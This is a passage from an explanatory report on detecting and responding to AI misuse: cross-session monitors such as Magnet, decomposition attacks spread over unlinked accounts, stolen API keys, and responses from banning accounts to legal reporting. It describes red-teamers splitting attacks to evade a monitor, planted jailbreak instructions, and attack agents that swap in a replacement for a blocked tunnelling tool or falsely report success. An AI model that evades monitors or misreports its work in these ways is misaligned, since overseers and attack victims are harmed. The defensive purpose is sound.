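Six people then spent two months trying to beat the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs and could see the monitor's scores and clusters while they worked. They found that the monitor could split one attack across neighbouring clusters, which delayed the judge's review. Ambiguous material could also stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the design so that each request counts towards several related clusters.

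Unexpectedly, the monitor in the exercise also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks. People attempting jailbreaks tend to reuse variants of the same attempt, even after switching accounts, and the variants end up near each other. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose at first but levelled off after several thousand tokens. The monitor also caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which the attackers tried to mislead the judge.

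This may be the more useful result, because a stateful monitor can use an attacker's failed attempts to help detect the next one. However, all of these attempts came from six people, who may have repeated themselves more than a large number of strangers would.

### Why a flag should not lead to an automatic ban

One of the simulated traffic streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse something in about 400 of the benign conversations. Even if it stopped all the harmful ones, most of the conversations with refusals would be benign. That share would be much higher if misuse were rarer, as the base-rate arithmetic for single tasks showed.

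If each conversation carried an independent 1.47% risk of a wrongful refusal, an honest user who has 20 conversations a month would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one wrongful refusal. A wrongful ban would be more serious than a refusal because it could stop a firm's work. The benign traffic in the test came from coding and web tasks, which probably include little legitimate security testing, so the rate of wrongful refusals on a real service could be higher.

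A ban based on a cluster would also be hard to appeal, because part of the evidence against each user is what other people wrote, which the provider normally can't show them. It seems reasonable to let such a monitor refuse a single request or refer an account for human review, but not close accounts.

### Magnet and the list of what a user has obtained

Magnet, a detector Isak and Dressman published in August 2026, records what each user has obtained from the model and ignores what the user claims to want. They reason that anyone can give an innocent purpose for a request, but what the model produced is harder to disguise.

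Experts first break each kind of attack into the components it requires. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet combines the sessions with a bitwise OR, so a component counts as present if it appeared in any session. It flags the user when the combined list covers a chosen share of the components for any one kind of attack.

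Here is how it works for an attack with four components:

| Session | Obtained in this session | Combined list | Share of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1000 | 1000 | 25% |
| Wednesday | 0010 | 1010 | 50% |
| Friday | 0100 | 1110 | 75% |

With a threshold of 75%, Magnet flags the user on Friday. Adding any number of harmless sessions in between, or asking for Monday's component again, would not change the list.

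Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios. They compared it with a detector that judged each session separately and another that gave a language model the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history. The counts below assume an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, which fits the published percentages. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

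| Detector | Attacks caught, of 168 | False alarms, of 168 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from looking across sessions. Magnet's lead over the 20-message detector is only five attacks, which could easily be chance. Isak and Dressman also argue for their design on the grounds that a short list of suspicious messages can omit part of an attack that looks harmless until the other parts arrive. When they added heavy clutter to the histories, the 20-message detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

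*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), which introduced the ranked list of messages, reports better results for it. In its tests, the short ranked list was the only language-model method that kept its recall when attackers adapted their wording. A model that read the full log did badly, as did one that judged each session separately. Giving a model the user's entire history does not seem to be enough, although the two papers differ on what to select from it.

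Six false alarms in 168 is a rate of 3.6%, so Magnet's flags are no better suited to automatic bans than the stateful monitor's. The rate could also rise over time, because a component never leaves the list. Suppose each ordinary session has an independent 1% chance of supplying each of the four components. About 0.3% of honest users would have at least three of them after 10 sessions, and 53% would after 100. A web developer, for instance, may have good reasons to ask for a login form, an email template and hosting instructions, which are the components Isak and Dressman suggest for a phishing attack.

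The researchers added harmless sessions to the attackers' histories and found that this made little difference to whether Magnet caught them. That test doesn't measure how often Magnet would flag an honest person after a year of use. Letting old components expire would help, but Magnet would then miss slower attacks.

### Which method suits which misuse

Magnet assumes that the attacker keeps one account. Brown and colleagues' monitor doesn't, and this is the most important practical difference between them.

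| | Stateful monitor | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence kept | Suspicious excerpts from many users, grouped by similarity | A yes-or-no list of components for each user |
| Explanation given | A score and a verdict; a reviewer has to read the excerpts to see why | "Three of the four components" of a named attack |
| Privacy | Keeps text, and puts different users' conversations in front of one judge | Needs no text after reading a session, but builds a lasting record on each account |
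| Unknown attacks | Can catch them if the parts resemble each other and look somewhat suspicious | Misses any attack that the experts haven't listed |
| Several accounts | Can group them | Sees them as separate users |

Magnet's explanation is an advantage in an appeal, because a user can answer the claim that she obtained three particular things, and a reviewer can check it if someone has kept the text. The stateful monitor is better at noticing something new, but it relies on the parts of an attack resembling each other, and the parts of some attacks have little in common. Magnet doesn't rely on resemblance, so the components on its list can be as different as a web page and an email.

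Liao and colleagues trained a small model to find earlier requests that serve the same hidden aim as a new one, even if the topics look unrelated. They then passed the new request and the related earlier ones to a classifier together. The small model found related requests better than much larger general-purpose models did. Like the stateful monitor, this method requires the provider to keep earlier requests.

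### When nothing links the accounts

Magnet could combine the lists from several accounts if the provider knew that the accounts belonged to the same person. Without that knowledge, combining them is dangerous. Suppose three accounts have the lists 1000, 0010 and 0100. The provider's records could be identical whether the accounts belong to one person who has three-quarters of an attack or to three strangers who each have a quarter.

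Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove this observation mathematically. If nothing the provider can see depends on who combines the answers, no analysis of the requests can reveal who does, even with a perfect understanding of what each request is for. In their experiments, a hypothetical monitor that knew which accounts shared answers stopped every attack without blocking any innocent request. The realistic monitors, which lacked that knowledge, did badly. An adapted version of Brown and colleagues' monitor blocked nothing when it could refuse at most 1% of similar innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

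The two sets of results are compatible. Sun and colleagues compared the attack with innocent requests for exactly the same kinds of help, so the monitor had almost no way to tell them apart by content. Brown and colleagues' attacks left some traces in the text, and their monitor had a looser limit on false alarms. How well stateful monitoring works on a real service probably depends on which situation is more common, and neither paper measured that.

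Sun and colleagues conclude that useful protection needs more than the requests themselves, such as reliable links between accounts, a real barrier to creating new identities, or control over how people can use the answers. More capable monitors won't remove this requirement.

### How investigators link accounts

Providers' investigators have some of the evidence that these detectors lack. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, device characteristics, login tokens and network addresses. Neowin's *Anthropic accuses China of 'industrial-scale' attempt to steal Claude's abilities* reports that Anthropic connected about 24,000 fraudulent accounts using network addresses, information attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. Industry partners confirmed some of the links. The people behind those accounts were collecting Claude's answers to train other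 models, but investigators could use the same evidence in cases of hacking or fraud.

Investigators also look at how people work. Anthropic found GTG-1002 by combining evidence from separate sessions. The ShinyHunters affiliates seemed unconnected at first because they had their own tools and routines, but Anthropic linked them by their common approach and objectives. The members of GTG-10007 worked on separate projects but shared tools and infrastructure.

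None of these clues is conclusive. Anthropic attributes one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to Alibaba, and says the traffic quickly moved to a second pool after the company banned the first. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because different organisations had used the same reselling services. A shared network address may therefore identify a reseller with many customers instead of one attacker. The quick move also suggests that a ban achieves little unless the provider can recognise the same people when they return.

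Stolen API keys create the opposite problem, because one account then contains the work of two people. GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist, ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. If a thief used the bookkeeper's key, Magnet would add everything the thief obtained to her list. An investigator has to separate the two users before judging either, perhaps by looking for a sudden change in the kind of work or the tools in use. A similar problem arises when a company serves thousands of customers through one key, because combining their sessions could make unrelated, honest customers look like one well-equipped criminal.

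### Keeping users' histories

Detecting misuse across sessions and accounts requires a record of what users did. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026 requires the company to keep prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had an agreement that it would keep nothing. Anthropic's stated reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one jailbreak.

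By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, for example after an automated flag. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

These limits reduce the risk of casual snooping, but a hospital or law firm that has promised its clients not to share their information can still object. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode existing agreements and that customers could not opt out. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes Anthropic's prediction that the policy would be "unpopular" with customers used to zero retention.

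A 30-day limit also restricts what a monitor can find, since some known operations have lasted longer. A provider could delete the text after a month and keep only a list like Magnet's. That would expose much less about each user, but nobody could check a disputed entry against the original conversation.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes another compromise, called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it under an encryption key that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI the type and severity of any problem, but not the text. Customers can examine the full alert and decide whether to share more in an appeal.

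OpenAI's developer rules allow it to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. People may then read content that its classifiers have flagged. For customers without a special agreement, OpenAI normally keeps its monitoring logs for up to 30 days, much as Anthropic does.

Anthropic announced a similar compromise in September 2026. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated monitoring checks a rolling window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials. Flags go to the customer's own staff for review, and no one at Anthropic has to read the text.

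Sending flags to the customer works well when someone has stolen the customer's key or one employee is misusing the service, but it is much less useful when the customer is the wrongdoer. OpenAI's version gives the provider more control, since the provider learns the type and severity of each problem and can act on them, but its staff would have to decide what to do without seeing the conversation.

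Separate storage may also make it harder to link accounts at different companies. A monitor can compare all the sessions inside one bank's storage, but an attacker may be using keys stolen from a bank, a retailer and a software firm. To connect them, the provider would have to compare data such as vectors or network addresses across all three, and vectors can reveal a good deal about the text they represent. Neither provider's announcement explains how its system would make this comparison.

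## Detecting misuse that the AI provider cannot see, and responding to it

A provider can link accounts only when their traffic passes through its own service, and attackers can avoid detection in several ways. They can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company sees the requests. They can use a host that keeps no records or doesn't look for misuse. They can also use a stolen API key, in which case the provider sees the requests but attributes them to a legitimate customer. Someone else then has to notice the misuse, such as the key's owner, the firm whose agent is following an outsider's instructions, the organisation under attack or the bank.

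### The trade in stolen AI keys

According to Anthropic, criminals want AI keys because they can sell them, run attacks at the owner's expense and hide behind the owner's name. Many keys come from customers who left them in public code, phone apps or websites. Brokers pass them to unofficial resellers of cheap AI access, who use each key until it stops working. Some resellers also steal from their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent the buyers' requests to a different model and stole the buyers' Anthropic logins.

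Thieves can automate the whole process. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* describes an attacker who exploited a known flaw in web servers and took more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims. AIAIAI.FYI's *React2Keys campaign stole 50,000+ credentials from 19,000 hosts via React2Shell flaw* (2026) dates the campaign to 9–19 November, or about 1,700 victims a day. Only some of the credentials were AI keys; the total also includes passwords for databases, cloud accounts and payment services. According to IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026), the attacker tested the AI keys against about ten providers and ran requests on victims' Claude Code subscriptions.

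GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist who operated for a month with stolen keys, used them mainly to hide attack traffic among the owners' own. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that found keys in public software packages, checked that they worked and spread requests across them. If such a campaign needed $300 of computing a day and used 100 keys (invented numbers), each owner's bill would rise by only $3 a day. The harm was much larger than the bills. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns, and used this and other stolen data to build a dark-web service where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

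The criminals in GTG-50020 used stolen keys to get computing power. They used planted instructions to steal one AI company's keys for several providers, and their system then switched to those keys automatically. They kept attacking the company while it paid for part of the attack.

Some attackers don't need a key, because many owners leave AI models open to the internet. In October 2026 the security firm Symantec described an agent that looks for such models and uses them to plan and run attacks. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the agent's operators sent it their entire set of instructions, including a jailbreak and about 74 tool definitions (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). The operators instructed the model to find new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency-mining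 software, and they allowed it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the decoy didn't run any of the tools, so the finding is good evidence of what the operators intended but not of how many break-ins they achieved. If the hijacked model runs on its owner's server, no AI company sees the requests. If it is a gateway to a paid service, the provider sees them under the owner's account and may ban the owner.

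### What the owner of a key can watch

Spending is the easiest thing to monitor, but a spending alert can miss a cheap attack. BabidiGhost's recorded model bill of about $27 averaged less than 70 cents a day. An alert is more likely to catch a reseller who shares one key among many customers.

The time and origin of requests are more useful for detecting misuse at a small firm than at a large one. The bookkeeper's agent runs during office hours from one office, so requests at 3 a.m. from a cloud server abroad are worth investigating. A company with staff in ten countries would see legitimate requests like these every night. A careful thief can also route traffic through a computer near the victim.

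The kind of request an agent makes is harder to disguise. An agent that pays invoices has no reason to use a network scanner or switch to a model its owner never chose. But if a provider's usage page shows only counts and costs, the owner can't check what the requests were for.

It is probably more reliable to compare the scaffold's log of every request it sends with the provider's record of every request it receives. If the scaffold logged 390 requests on Tuesday and the provider recorded 460, somebody else may have sent the other 70. A thief can't hide this gap by working slowly or in office hours. Automatic retries can create small gaps, so the owner needs to know what size of gap is normal. Each application also needs its own key. The comparison doesn't help if the thief gives orders through the firm's own agent, because those requests appear in both records.

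IntelFusions also recommends checking cloud and AI accounts for new users, unexpected deployments and changes to the models they may use. When a stolen cloud account in the React2Keys campaign lacked access to Anthropic's models, a script filled in the application form, so an application that nobody at the firm made is a very clear sign of theft.

### What the agent's owner can watch

If a stranger is giving orders to a firm's agent, the firm can look at what the agent did. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to give each agent a distinct identity, limit its permissions and monitor its activity, according to a summary by Cunningham (2026), of the security firm Darktrace. The distinct identity matters for detection because, if a bookkeeper's agent logs in as her, the mail service's record of 3,000 exported messages won't show whether she, her agent or a thief exported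 them.

A useful action log records the time of each tool call, the credential it used, who approved it and the result. The agent must not be able to edit the log. A day after Symantec's decoy received the agent's instructions, a request from another address delivered a script that installs mining software and erases logs.

Unusual exports and new devices are good signs of misuse because attackers have trouble doing without them. GTG-20006, the Russian group that stole whole mailboxes, also used AI to register its own devices with victims' organisations, which helped it keep its access. A small firm that adds five devices a year can check each one by asking the employee. The number of exports that triggers an alert should depend on the agent's job. If an agent normally opens 20 emails a day to find invoices, someone should be alerted when it tries to open 2,000. A patient thief could still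 copy 20 a day without triggering that alert.

### What the attacked network can watch

Attackers who use their own agent never appear in the victim's agent logs, so the victim has to look for signs of the intrusion instead. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US government's cyber defence agency, CISA, reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI frameworks against US government bodies and critical infrastructure. CISA found that the frameworks use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and on more targets.

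Attackers who use these frameworks trade stealth for speed (Zorz, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, 2026), so their speed can reveal them. CISA recommends alerts for bursts of activity, security tools that stop working and outbound connections that a system doesn't normally make (ThreatRoundup, *CISA*, 2026).

An agent's reaction to failure can also reveal it. For example, when Operation Snowball's agent had a tool for tunnelling (hiding one kind of network traffic inside another) blocked, it replaced the tool. Defenders should therefore investigate when a tool is blocked, especially if an unknown program soon appears that does the same job. Mascellino reports that Malbear also recommends watching internal traffic for tunnelling.

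Agents can also be unusually persistent. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes a 2026 campaign in which one agent wrongly reported a success. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but the operator's system kept assigning work based on the false report. Ordinary scanning programs also repeat failed attempts, so repeated failures suggest automation but don't prove that an AI is involved.

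Early detection can work. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent seeking its cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies. But defenders may have little time to respond. One intruder compromised an internet provider's servers within 13 minutes, so an analyst who took half an hour to read the alert would have been too late.

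CISA has called for faster containment of intrusions, as Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. It also wants organisations to name in advance the people who can isolate each system, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CISA warns attackers use AI agent frameworks like ARTEX and PentAGI* (2026). Software could isolate a system in seconds, but a false alarm would then cut off a working one. That may be acceptable for one office computer but not for the system that holds a hospital's patient records.

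### What the bank can watch

A bank sees the payee, amount and speed of an agent's payments, even though it can't see the prompt or the tool calls. If a firm usually makes ten payments a week, the bank could hold the fourth payment in any hour. In the earlier invented example of $5,000 payments, that rule would have stopped the agent after three payments, totaling $15,000.

One forged invoice for an ordinary amount wouldn't trigger that rule. The bank's best clue would be that the roofer the firm has paid for years suddenly has a new account number. The bank could hold the payment until someone phones the roofer on a number from an older invoice. Many banks in the UK and the euro area also compare the payee's name with the name on the account, though a thief can open an account under a similar name.

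Fraud rules based on human customers may wrongly flag legitimate agents, which can pay several bills in a minute or shop at night. A separate account for the agent would let the bank compare each payment with the agent's own history. It would also cap the agent's spending if the firm kept little money in it. There seem to be no public figures for how often banks catch payments by misused agents, or how many legitimate payments by agents they block.

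### Decoys for AI intruders

A decoy system, or honeypot, looks like a real target but has no legitimate users. Almost anyone who accesses it is therefore uninvited, so it produces far fewer false alarms than other monitors. It is harder to tell whether the visitor is an AI agent, a person or an ordinary attack program.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, has run decoy servers for this purpose since October 2024. They contain hidden instructions that a language model may follow but an ordinary program would ignore. The researchers also time the replies, since a language model tends to respond more slowly than a simple program and faster than a person. According to Dropzone AI, the decoys had logged more than 12.4 million interaction attempts by August 2025, and only a small subset showed signs of AI.

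That result predates nearly all the agent-run attacks described earlier, so it is a poor guide to how common they are now. It was probably an undercount even then, because an agent that ignores the hidden instructions can look like an ordinary program, and a program that an AI wrote beforehand may show no sign of AI.

Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for open models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files. The captured agent was a rare and useful find. Decoys like these attract attackers who scan the internet widely, but they are unlikely to catch someone who is targeting a particular victim.

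A small firm can use the same idea more cheaply by leaving a fake password in the bookkeeper's mailbox and setting an alert for any attempt to use it. The alert would work whether a thief or the bookkeeper's own jailbroken agent had found the password.

### How many attacks go undetected

Files left open to the internet exposed Operation Snowball and BabidiGhost in November 2026, and the same mistake exposed several other campaigns. In July, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, found a China-based attacker whose agent had accidentally published its home directory, according to Breached.Company. CloudSEK reconstructed another operation from its operator's exposed home directory. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a group with an estimated 62 targets.

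If one operator in twenty makes this mistake, and researchers find half of those who do, then they discover about one campaign in forty. Nobody knows the real fractions, but most attackers are probably not this careless.

Internet scans give another rough indication of misuse that the AI provider cannot see. In early November, the security company Censys found 1,465 machines running exposed copies of ARTEX, an AI framework for testing and attacking networks (Lake, 2026, *ARTEX*). Poireault (2026) wrote in *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* that ARTEX use could be spreading far beyond the known cases. By December, researchers had identified 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels (The Hacker News, 2026, *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*).

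Finding a control panel doesn't prove an attack, because professional testers use such tools too. One user may also appear at several addresses, and the scans miss anyone who keeps the panel off the public internet. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies attackers had breached with these frameworks, so official figures don't resolve the uncertainty.

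### The response, in order

Once somebody notices misuse, the first steps in responding should take minutes. They need little evidence, because a mistake wastes only a few hours of work. Later steps need more evidence because they affect other people.

| Step | Who can take it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Its owner or the AI provider | One credible alert |
| Revoke its credentials | The owner and the services that issued them | A realistic chance that someone has copied or misused them |
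| Keep the logs | The owner, the provider and the bank | The same alert |
| Undo what can be undone | The owner and the bank | A record of what changed, and when the attack began |
| Tell victims | Whoever held their data or money | Good reason to think the attack affected them |
| Restrict or ban the account | The AI provider | Evidence of who gave the orders |
| Share indicators | Whoever investigated | Technical traces, checked for innocent explanations |
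| Report to authorities | The firm or the provider | Whatever the law requires, usually well short of proof |

The owner should stop the agent by cutting it off from its tools and the network but not delete it, because its memory and temporary files may be the best evidence. The owner also needs to stop any scheduled jobs. GTG-20006, for example, had jobs that automatically renewed stolen access tokens.

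**Revoking credentials** once is often not enough. The React2Keys attacker added a login key to victims' servers so he could return after the owner had fixed the flaw and changed the passwords. ThreatRoundup reports that BabidiGhost's agent created extra administrator accounts for the same reason. The owner therefore has to replace every credential the machine held, then look for keys, accounts and devices that appeared after the break-in began. Some malware that steals AI logins stays on the victim's computer and takes the next login too, so a new key is safe only after the malware is removed.

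**Keeping the logs** is urgent because other organizations delete their copies after a set time. If an AI provider deletes its records after 30 days, and the owner discovers a 40-day attack on its last day, the records from the first ten days are already gone. The owner should ask the provider and the bank to preserve their records on the day of discovery, before anyone knows which ones matter.

**Undoing the damage** depends on knowing when the attack began, because a backup from the day before the attack was discovered may already contain the attacker's back door. Victims should report fraudulent payments to their bank immediately, even if the investigation has hardly started.

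**Telling victims** helps even when nobody can recover their data. BabidiGhost's operator had already used stolen data for personalised scam messages, and the stolen records included insurance customers' social security and bank account numbers. Victims who know a thief has those details are more likely to distrust a message that quotes them. A notice should separate what the firm has confirmed from what only the agent or attacker has claimed, so that people don't worry about a theft that may not have happened.

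### Bans and appeals

Before banning an account, a provider needs to know who instructed the agent. If a thief used a bookkeeper's access key, the provider should cancel the key and help her replace it. If someone planted instructions for the agent in an invoice, a ban would punish the victim and leave the attacker free to send another. Sign-in records and the account owner's logs can help distinguish these cases.

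When a user appeals, the provider should give them the dates and kind of suspected misuse, with enough detail to answer. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal, and the provider should keep the evidence until the appeal ends. In the meantime, it could let the user download files but not run an agent. A firm that depends on its agent could lose a week's work to a mistaken ban, so blocking only the dangerous tools is often a better first step.

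Bans and refusals can also push people towards models that nobody monitors. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator in Taiwan who used 12 agents to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped to build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses. The operator switched to local models with their refusals removed, which were less effective and often made mistakes. They skipped a Honduran military base because they classed it as out of scope. The campaign still breached universities and emergency services and stole medical data.

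In this case, refusals made the attacker less capable but also left the providers unable to see the attack. That is probably a good trade while local models are much weaker than the providers' models, but it gets worse as local models improve. A provider could instead leave a suspect's account open to learn more, but victims may be harmed in the meantime. Leaving the account open seems hard to justify once an attack on a real network has begun.

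Cancelling access may only interrupt a determined operator. BabidiGhost's operator carried on for at least 11 days after his agent lost an API key. Removing software has similar limits. Most of the ARTEX control panels (7,596 of 8,427) first appeared after the tool was removed from GitHub, which had hosted its code.

### Verified access for security professionals

Security professionals need some of the same help as attackers, and a model can't distinguish them by what they say about themselves. Several commercial models required BOSSAI's operator to prove that the work was legal and refused when no proof came. Acronis doesn't know whether they would have accepted a forged letter. A provider that checks the person and their employer outside the conversation has much better evidence.

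Google's Fairwind Program offers selected organisations a specialised model for finding and fixing software flaws. Participants may give access only to their internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams, according to Radware's *Cyberthreats Reach the Automated Tipping Point*. This rule is easy for a bank with a security department to meet, but it may exclude a freelance tester who does the same work.

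Verification should also cover what the tester may attack, because a real security professional can still exceed a client's permission. If a verified tester has permission to test one company's network, a request aimed at another company should lead to a new check. Anthropic found groups trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes, so the accounts of these vendors, evaluators and programme members need closer monitoring than ordinary ones.

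### Sharing indicators and reporting

Indicators are traces that other defenders can search for, such as network addresses, file fingerprints and account names. CloudSEK published the login key that the React2Keys attacker left on victims' servers. The key is a good indicator because no honest owner would have it. Network addresses are less reliable, and blocking them carelessly could cut off innocent people. ThreatRoundup warns that several of BabidiGhost's addresses belong to shared hosting or proxies, and the agent itself ran on a hijacked server. File fingerprints can quickly stop matching when agents rebuild their malware after each detection, as GTG-20006's did. Descriptions of behaviour probably stay useful longer.

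Legal reporting duties mostly depend on the harm and the kind of organisation, not on whether an AI was involved. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The first report can be incomplete, so a firm shouldn't wait until it knows exactly what its agent did. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to extend the deadline to 96 hours, so firms should check which deadline applies.

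The EU's NIS2 directive is stricter for organisations in important sectors such as energy and health. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later. In the United States, rules from 2023 give listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding it is material. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, directs CISA to require critical infrastructure operators to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Operators need to check whether CISA's rule is in force and covers them.

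AI developers' own duties are narrower. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, generally within 15 days. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would exclude most thefts by a jailbroken agent.

A small firm may have no legal duty to tell the police, but a report can help with recovering money and connecting cases. On 1 December 2026 the FBI's director promoted Countershift, a six-step approach partly meant to simplify reporting (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). The bookkeeper should also tell the AI provider, even if no law requires it. The provider may have seen only a valid key and ordinary-looking requests, and her report could connect those requests to the same thief's use of other customers' keys.
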